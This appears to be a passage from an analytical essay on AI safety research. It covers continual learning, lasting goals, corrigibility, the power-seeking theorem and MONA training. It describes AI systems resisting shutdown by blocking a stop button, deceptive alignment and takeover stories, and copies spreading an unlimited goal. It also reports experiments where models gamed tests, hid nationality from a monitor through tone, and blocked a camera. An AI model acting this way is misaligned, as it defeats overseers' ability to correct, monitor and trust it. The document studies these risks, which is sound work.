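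The models could keep everything they discover as text and read it when they need it. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because language models struggle with large bodies of interrelated ideas that were absent from their training. He gives the example of linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that deals with vectors and matrices. Its concepts, such as rank, determinants and eigenvectors, depend on one another. If adults from before its invention each had an hour to work on it and left notes for the next person, Byrnes thinks they would fail however many took part, because each would need far more than an hour to understand the existing concepts well enough to add to them.

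The example shows that notes can't always replace understanding. But an hour is short for a person because people read and learn slowly, whereas a language model can read a long set of notes very quickly. Its success then depends on how well it can use them. One could test this by training a model on text that contains no linear algebra, giving it a textbook on the subject, and asking it questions that require several of the concepts at once.

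Many researchers are more hopeful about notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, observes that the field largely treats continual learning, or learning after training, as managing what is in the model's context. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better use of memory and documents will make continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Even if that prediction is correct, it would not show that notes are enough to build whole new sciences.

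The other option is to update the models' weights with what they discover. Developers then need a way to decide which ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that if the models keep whatever they rate as correct, their mistakes will build on one another until the system produces nonsense.

Suppose each new idea builds on the one before, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. After 50 ideas, the chance that all of them are right is about 8%. If a test catches 90% of the wrong ideas and the models replace them, the chance rises to about 77%. After 500 ideas, it falls to 7% even with the test, so the models would also need to recheck earlier work.

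Gwern's *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* argues that training new language models on the outputs of old ones need not harm the new models, and that there is no sharp line between this practice and methods like AlphaZero's. AlphaZero learned entirely from its own games without its play getting worse, but the rules of chess determined who won each game. Self-training therefore fits Byrnes's point when something reliable checks the outputs.

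Such a check is harder to find outside games. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose training a model on targets it produces itself, because explicit reward functions are often unavailable. This could help a model learn new skills, but it doesn't explain how a model alone in the box would tell good new ideas from bad ones.

Byrnes concludes that the selection must be "grounded in consequentialism", and that it will gradually replace the influence of pretraining. The box does seem to need some test of results, but that test could be a program that checks proofs or an experiment in the virtual world, neither of which has desires. The need for a test doesn't settle whether centuries of such selection would also produce agents with lasting goals.

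The virtual world also limits what the models could achieve. People in 30,000 BC had no outside teachers, but they had the real world to study. Models in the virtual world could work on mathematics without limit, but they could learn only as much physics or biology as the designers had put into the simulation. If they discovered little, that might reflect the limits of the simulation more than those of the models.

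### Copying the process of invention

A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that the thought experiment shows only that today's models are poor imitators. People in the box would invent things, so a perfect imitation of people would too. In the commenter's view, the models fail because they do not imitate how people learn.

Byrnes replies that models can copy what people know at a given time much better than they can copy how people learn. Suppose 1,000 people spend a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and keep diaries. A model trained on the diaries would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes. He doesn't think it would learn how to make sense of a field nobody has invented yet.

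He compares this to imitating AlphaZero as it improves through self-play. A network could learn to play as AlphaZero did on its first day of training or its tenth. To reproduce the improvement, and to continue it past the last day in the records, the network would have to run something like AlphaZero's tree search and its updates after each game. It could learn little about how to do that from records of the moves alone.

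Imitation can recover a learning process in simpler cases. After the parcel at E disappeared, the Q-learning robot wasted four trips with a learning rate of 0.5, but would have wasted two with a rate of 1. Suppose an imitator is told that the robot uses Q-learning and only has to infer the learning rate. Four wasted trips would rule out a rate of 1. With enough observations, the imitator could find the right rate and then learn the best routes in a new town without being shown any.

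In this example, the imitator acquires its learning rule by imitation, then uses rewards in the new town to learn the routes. The commenter is therefore right that an imitator could go beyond what its teacher knew, and Byrnes is right that the new knowledge comes from selection by results. His follow-up, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), similarly argues that if developers give a language model a program that keeps collecting data and updating the weights, any continual learning comes from that program and not from imitation.

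The example is easy because the imitator starts with the form of the learning rule. Nobody knows the brain's learning rule, and Byrnes argues that it lies far outside anything a language model could infer from text. Some evidence points the other way. Wang and colleagues' recurrent networks learned new tasks with their weights fixed, though the tasks were tiny. People also record some of their process of discovery in laboratory notebooks and in forum threads where they correct one another, and language models have learned to check their work partly from such text. But these records don't show how a mathematician's intuitions change over ten years.

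People disagree about how hard continual learning will be. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has said that it may be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Their optimism is compatible with Byrnes's argument, which allows for a solution that selects ideas by their results.

### The human case

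Humanity is the best evidence that a system can go far beyond its training data. Byrnes notes that our brains have had the same basic design since the Pleistocene, and that our ancestors had no examples of writing or engineering to copy. He attributes their achievements to reinforcement learning and model-based planning in the brain.

Byrnes gives the example of a mathematician, Bob, who tries a proof strategy that fails. Bob is then less likely to try that strategy on a similar problem, and Byrnes counts this change as reinforcement learning. Bob relies on many such changes to become an expert, and he needs more whenever he has to get used to a concept he invented the day before.

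The experiments on people and rats support part of this argument, but they don't establish the much larger claim that planning and learning from reward account for the invention of algebra.

People also copy one another constantly, but Byrnes thinks this differs from the imitation that language models do. A language model can directly output the word it predicts, whereas a child who hears a word still has to work out how to move their mouth to produce it, because predicting a sound doesn't supply the muscle commands needed to make it. In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning entirely determines the competent behaviour of brains.

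This is an important difference in mechanism, but it matters less for the origin of ideas. A pupil who learns long division may need practice and encouragement to master each step, but the method still came from the teacher rather than from the pupil's own search for whatever gave the right answers.

A commenter argues that people are special because they can form abstractions, not because of reinforcement learning, since AlphaZero easily beats them in games with fixed rules. Byrnes largely agrees. He thinks that what makes people special is in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that the brain's reward system is not particularly sophisticated. But he argues that a cortex without reinforcement learning could do almost nothing useful. The human case may therefore show that invention requires selection by results, without showing that such selection is the main source of people's ability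 to invent.

Cultural progress is also spread over many people. Each generation learns what it can and gives the next a better start, and AI developers could do something similar by training each model on the previous model's best work. Someone or something still has to identify that work. Human societies do this partly through experiments and practical success, but also through fashion and prestige, and they have made progress despite many bad choices. This suggests that selection by results can be enough even when it is slow and unreliable, provided that people can later correct their mistakes.

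### Discoveries in 2026

Byrnes wrote in February 2026 that language models could not yet invent new paradigms and industries as people can. Later that year, AI companies reported discoveries relevant to that claim.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs may contain errors. A Lean proof gives strong assurance that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't establish that the theorem is new or important, or that the formal statement captures what mathematicians meant.

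If many of the results are new and correct, they count against the idea that language models can only repeat what people have already proved, but they don't show that imitation alone can produce such results. Mathematics is unusually well suited to training by reward, so we can't tell how much imitation and reward each contributed without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. However it was trained, a model that tries many proofs and keeps those that pass the checker is also selecting by outcome at inference time.

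These results would not have surprised Yudkowsky much either. In 2021 he told Ngo that a system might prove theorems somewhat beyond human reach by combining a great many shallow patterns with a deep search. He thought that even a GPT-3-like system for mathematics would need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct the search, though that framework might not make the system much of an agent.

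The evidence from biology is harder to interpret. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery depended on unpublished human data, and it is weak evidence of how far a model can go alone.

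Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This fits the view that models are better at carrying out known methods than at judging which new ideas are worth keeping, though there were only two cases.

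None of these results was obtained under conditions close to those of the sealed box. In a better test, a model would build on its own results for many rounds, with no person choosing which to keep, and experts would then judge whether the later work was still sound. Running the test both with and without an automatic check on each result would show how much the model's progress depended on selection.

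## Whether planning brings lasting goals

A route-finder plans a route to whatever address someone types in, and it no longer has the goal of reaching that address once the trip is over. Many arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous concern a different kind of system, whose goal stays the same from task to task and is about what happens after the current task ends. Even if Byrnes is right that machines can go far beyond human knowledge only by choosing actions for their results, they might still do it without such a goal.

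### Coherence and flexibility

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that doubts some well-known predictions of disaster, begins with a rat that has learned to respond to a note by walking three steps to a lever and pressing it. The experimenters then put the rat six steps away. If it only repeats its old movements, it will stop halfway and paw the air. If we expect it to walk all six steps and press the lever, we are treating it as having a goal.

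The essay gives internal coherence and behavioural flexibility as two marks of having a goal. A system is internally coherent if, in a given setting, all its parts work towards the same result. It is behaviourally flexible if it still reaches that result when something is in the way. A cactus is coherent, since its spines help it survive, but it isn't flexible, because it grows them even in a greenhouse. An ant with a certain parasite lacks coherence, because it looks for food like other ants but climbs a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it.

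According to the essay, developers are likely to build AI systems with both marks, because a useful assistant has to work steadily at a task and get around problems. But neither mark requires a lasting goal, since a system could be very flexible while pursuing a new goal every hour.

### The Preference and Planning Assumptions

The essay examines two stories of AI takeover. In Hubinger's, a system behaves well during training only because this serves a long-term goal of its own, which is known as deceptive alignment. In Cotra's, a system trained on flawed human ratings comes to value reward itself, and seizes control after deployment to secure more of it. According to the essay, both stories need two assumptions:

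- The Preference Assumption: by default, training gives a system preferences about outcomes beyond the current episode, and these preferences stay the same in every context.
- The Planning Assumption: by default, the system plans to bring about the outcomes that score highest by its own preferences.

The essay calls the combination "Consequentialist Planning". This is a much stronger requirement than Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning, which a system can meet even if its goal changes every minute.

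To show that capable systems could lack the combination, the essay describes an assistant that follows instructions helpfully and harmlessly. One user asks it to make sure they are on time for a meeting next Thursday, so it sets reminders and picks a sensible hour. Another asks it to investigate a scientific question. The assistant plans well both times, and its first goal concerns an event after the conversation ends, but each goal comes from the prompt. The assistant's pursuit of some outcome in every episode doesn't imply that it pursues the same outcome in all of them.

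A deceptive system would need everything this assistant needs, plus a goal of its own and a way to tell when it could safely act on that goal. The essay argues that these extra parts would not raise the training score, so training should tend to remove them.

Real systems may fall between the two. The detours to useless keys that Arghal and colleagues found look more like a habit carried over from other tasks than a long-term plan, but they show that the prompt does not determine everything a model pursues.

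### Arguments that goals will last

One argument for expecting lasting goals is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and a goal without limits may be simpler than one with them. For example, "get diamonds" is shorter than "get diamonds, but only until this task ends". According to the essay, this argument assumes that the network starts with an unlimited goal and then has to add a limit, but some goals, such as baking bread or winning a chess match, already have end points.

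A bias toward simplicity probably favours a rule that holds across tasks, because a network can't store a separate goal for each of millions of prompts. But "do what the prompt asks" is also such a rule, and it doesn't refer to any distant outcome.

According to a related argument, a well-behaved system probably has a long-term goal that doesn't match what people want, because many long-term goals would give it a reason to behave well during training and only a few of those goals match. The essay responds with a parody by Quintin Pope. An image generator could draw any of countless llamas in its early layers and erase it before drawing the requested picture, but nobody concludes that image generators secretly draw llamas. The number of possible long-term goals matters only if we already have a reason to expect the system to have one.

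The essay also reconstructs an argument from Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks. If a system gives helpful results across many tasks, something must be selecting its outputs by a consistent criterion. For the system to do useful work, this criterion has to depend on what happens after the episode. A system that effectively satisfies its criterion will behave roughly as if it had a fixed utility function.

The essay accepts most of the first two steps. But the criterion could be "carry out the request without doing harm", which is the same everywhere even though the outcome pursued depends on the prompt. On the third step, any behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one that fits doesn't show that the network contains a fixed utility function.

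A commenter objects that harmlessness is itself a lasting goal, since "my actions don't cause significant harm" is about later outcomes and applies in every context. The essay's author replies that a concept of harm could limit which plans the system considers, even if the system never represents a harmless world as something to bring about. The commenter sees little difference, because the system prefers to avoid harm either way.

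A limit on new plans and a preference for a world in which the assistant's actions have caused no harm lead to different behavior in at least one kind of case. Suppose the assistant learns, during an unrelated task, that advice it gave last week is about to injure someone. The preference would lead it to drop the task and send a warning, and perhaps to do more drastic things, while the limit wouldn't lead it to do anything.

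The last argument, about goal preservation, is that a capable system might protect its temporary goals until they become permanent. An assistant that wants you to be on time next Thursday, for example, is more likely to succeed if it still wants this on Wednesday. The essay replies that you can have some reason to do something without having most reason to do it. Someone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people care more about other things. If the assistant wants you to be on time only because you asked, it should drop the goal when you cancel the meeting.

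This reply holds only if the assistant's concern for instructions outweighs its current goal every time. Another commenter imagines that a typo in a prompt gives one copy of a system an unlimited goal. That copy hacks into other computers and gives the same prompt to more copies. The goal then persists, even though the network's weights contain no lasting goal. The commenter adds that short episodes are a weak safeguard if a system can build a second AI during its episode and leave it running.

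A third comment recommends that developers give a model only the task, trusted reference material and the results it needs from earlier steps, leaving out its earlier thoughts. Otherwise a goal could pass from one episode to the next in the model's notes. Finding out whether an AI system has lasting goals therefore requires examining its memory and surrounding software as well as the network.

### Preferences about states and about courses of action

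Goals can also differ in whether they rank only the state of things at a certain time or whole courses of action. Suppose the delivery robot is on its way to E when its owner presses a stop button. The robot could block the button's signal, deliver the parcel, and unblock the signal before evening. This is its best choice if it ranks only how things stand in the evening, because the parcel is at E and the button works. A robot that ranks whole courses of action may instead prefer any day on which it obeys the button to any day on which it doesn't, in which case it stops and leaves the parcel undelivered.

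Byrnes draws this distinction in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, where corrigibility means a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. According to a well-known argument, an agent with preferences about future states should act as if it maximised a utility function over them, since otherwise it does worse by its own preferences. The robot that stops seems to violate this requirement only if we assume that its only preference is about where the parcel ends up.

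In a reply beneath *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes sketches an AI driven partly, but not completely, by long-term results. He thinks it could be only modestly less powerful than one driven completely by them. It could still modify itself and find creative ways to reach its goals, and it would keep its values after reflecting on them. The hard part would be training a system to have this mixture.

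Ranking courses of action doesn't by itself make an agent safe. A robot that wants as many deliveries as possible every day has preferences about a whole course of events, and has a reason to block the button every day.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a more specific restriction, in which developers would train an agent to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. The agent wouldn't prefer a long run to a short one, or the reverse. Thornley proves that an agent with such preferences, if it also meets some other conditions, maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

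Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries unless someone presses its stop button, which ends the run after one. Blocking the button would raise the chance of ten deliveries from 50% to 90%, but would use some battery power, making both the one-delivery run and the ten-delivery run slightly worse. An agent that simply maximises deliveries would block the button. Thornley's agent ignores the change from 50% to 90% and counts only the lost power, so it leaves the button alone. An agent like this could have a lasting goal and still let people switch it off. The proof describes how an agent with these preferences would behave, but doesn't establish whether training can reliably produce them.

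### The power-seeking theorem

Blocking a stop button would help with many goals besides delivering parcels. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Going left shuts it down for good. Going right takes it to a hall where it can't stay, and from there it can settle in the kitchen or the study. Only the long-run average reward counts. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, so going right is best in the other four. With 1,000 rooms off the hall, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,001 orders.

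The theorem generalises this to any two sets of long-run outcomes that meet two conditions. First, swapping some states for others turns every outcome in the smaller set into one in the larger set. Second, neither set shares any states with the remaining outcomes that could be best. When both hold, then for any reward function, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle its values among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

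Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the best possible return from there, and the average covers many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hall has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

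The result also applies to the video game Pac-Man, where meeting a ghost ends the game and staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes possible. For most reward functions, the best policy is therefore to avoid the ghost, even though most of those functions are very different from the game's score. Turner and colleagues suggest that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

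The results depend on strong assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes everything and acts optimally. The main theorem covers only agents that optimize long-run average reward. Another result holds at any discount factor but needs a symmetry that few environments have. An agent with a discount factor of 0 optimizes only immediate reward, so if rewards are random, it is as likely to go left as right.

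Optimal agents do not always seek power. In one small environment, an action leading to a state with a power of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while an action leading to a less powerful state, with a power of 2/3, is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because power depends on the average of the best returns, and a few very good outcomes can raise that average without making the action optimal more often. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats this example to warn against treating the claim that optimal agents tend to seek power as a tautology.

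The theorem is harder still to apply to trained agents. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal, and give an example where this matters. One door leads to two final states that are easy to reach. Another leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. An optimal agent has more options behind the second door, but any agent that must learn by trial and error has more behind the first.

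Counting every shuffled reward function equally is also questionable, since designers don't choose reward functions at random. As Turner later argued, a network trained on a reward need not pursue that reward, so a theorem about what is optimal for a reward function may not describe the network.

The theorem assumes the kind of lasting goal that is in dispute, because its agent judges everything by one fixed reward function into the far future. It supports the claim that a system with such a goal would often have a reason to avoid shutdown, but it is not evidence that training produces one.

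*Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further than the theorem. It takes the perspective of a superintelligent AI that wants to secure its own future, and predicts that the AI would avoid doing anything that might lead people to shut it down, or even make them suspicious. If this is right, good behaviour would be weak evidence that such a system was safe. But this argument also assumes that the AI already has long-term goals.

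### Ruthlessness by default

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning and model-based planning by default produce systems that pursue their goals ruthlessly, lying, cheating and stealing whenever that helps, with no concern for who gets hurt. He argues this because these methods exist to find whatever actions maximise an objective. Given the objective "It's good if the human is happy", a system would maximise the probability that the human is happy, which might mean forcibly drugging them. He says that people who worked with such algorithms in the 2010s will confirm this from experience, and he cites DeepMind's collection of specification-gaming cases.

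Byrnes uses "by default" to mean without techniques that nobody has invented yet, so he is claiming that developers don't know how to build a kind planner, not that one is impossible.

One reply is that a planner's value function may use learned concepts such as honesty or loyalty to score the planner's predictions of the world. A planner that gives dishonest plans a low score would not be ruthless. Byrnes expects training to distort such concepts, so that "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". If supervisors penalise only the lies they detect, their penalties don't train the value function to give undetected lies a low score.

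Even if the concept of honesty were accurate at first, a planner's search could find dishonest plans that its value function wrongly rates as honest, just as Liu and colleagues' planner exploited errors in its model. Developers will keep making planners more robust to such errors, because planners can't work otherwise, and this might help with honesty too. But a successful lie, unlike a misjudged movement, may never reveal that the value function was wrong.

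Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, suggests another reply, that a planner can exploit only what its model includes. It searched ruthlessly for winning moves but never tried to distract Kasparov, because its model contained only the game. Byrnes can accept this example, since he is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips. He worries about superintelligence, which would need a model of people.

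However, knowing about people doesn't give a system lasting goals. An assistant whose only goal is to get you to Thursday's meeting might still cancel someone else's booking to free a taxi. A system can disregard other people's interests while pursuing a goal that lasts one afternoon, and the damage it can do depends on how much it can achieve in that time.

People are the hardest case for Byrnes to explain, because they plan and learn from reward but are mostly not ruthless. He answers that evolution gave people social instincts, and that AI developers would have to add something comparable. Some people lack much of this concern for others and still plan very well, which supports his view that kindness doesn't come with the ability to plan. But people also show that a planner can care about others and still be useful.

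Language models may offer another. They learn from the writing of people who mostly have social instincts, and Byrnes agrees that imitation doesn't make them ruthless by default. One commenter thinks it more likely than not that developers can preserve a model's good character by continuing to train for it as the model learns new things. The commenter also points out that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often reinforces those values. Byrnes expects enough open-ended learning to swamp the original character, as in the sealed box. Neither has evidence from a system that has learned on its own for very long.

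### Training one step at a time

If distant rewards are what teach a system to scheme, developers could stop training on them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Instead of crediting an action with all the reward that follows it, MONA credits it only with

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the action will help later on.

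In the parcel example, moving to D or B gives an immediate reward of −1. An overseer who knows about both parcels adds 9 for D and 3 for B, so the robot learns to go to D, even though no reward propagates back from E. The foresight comes from the overseer, so if the overseer didn't know about the parcel at E, the robot wouldn't learn to fetch it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current ones. The MONA agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, but not by setting up a trick that brings reward later.

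The MONA paper tested its method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor rarely caught it. This model had learned to hide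 nationality in the tone of its rewrites, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

The third experiment used a grid world where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as the designers intended. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates very noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

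The approval has to come from judgement rather than results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to that copy through its tone, and the cheating returned.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as hard-coding test answers. It also limits what a system can learn. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who judged that move in advance would probably have marked it down, so a MONA agent might never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended against using the method on the systems of early 2025, which they thought posed limited risks. They intended it for systems whose strategies people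 can no longer evaluate.

The experiments are good evidence that shortening the training horizon can remove an incentive to cheat over several steps. They are much weaker evidence about lasting goals, because two of the settings had only two steps per episode and none let the agent affect anything after the episode ended. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a model might acquire a character that cheats this way even without a reward. A goal learned in pretraining could therefore survive, since MONA only stops later training from rewarding it.
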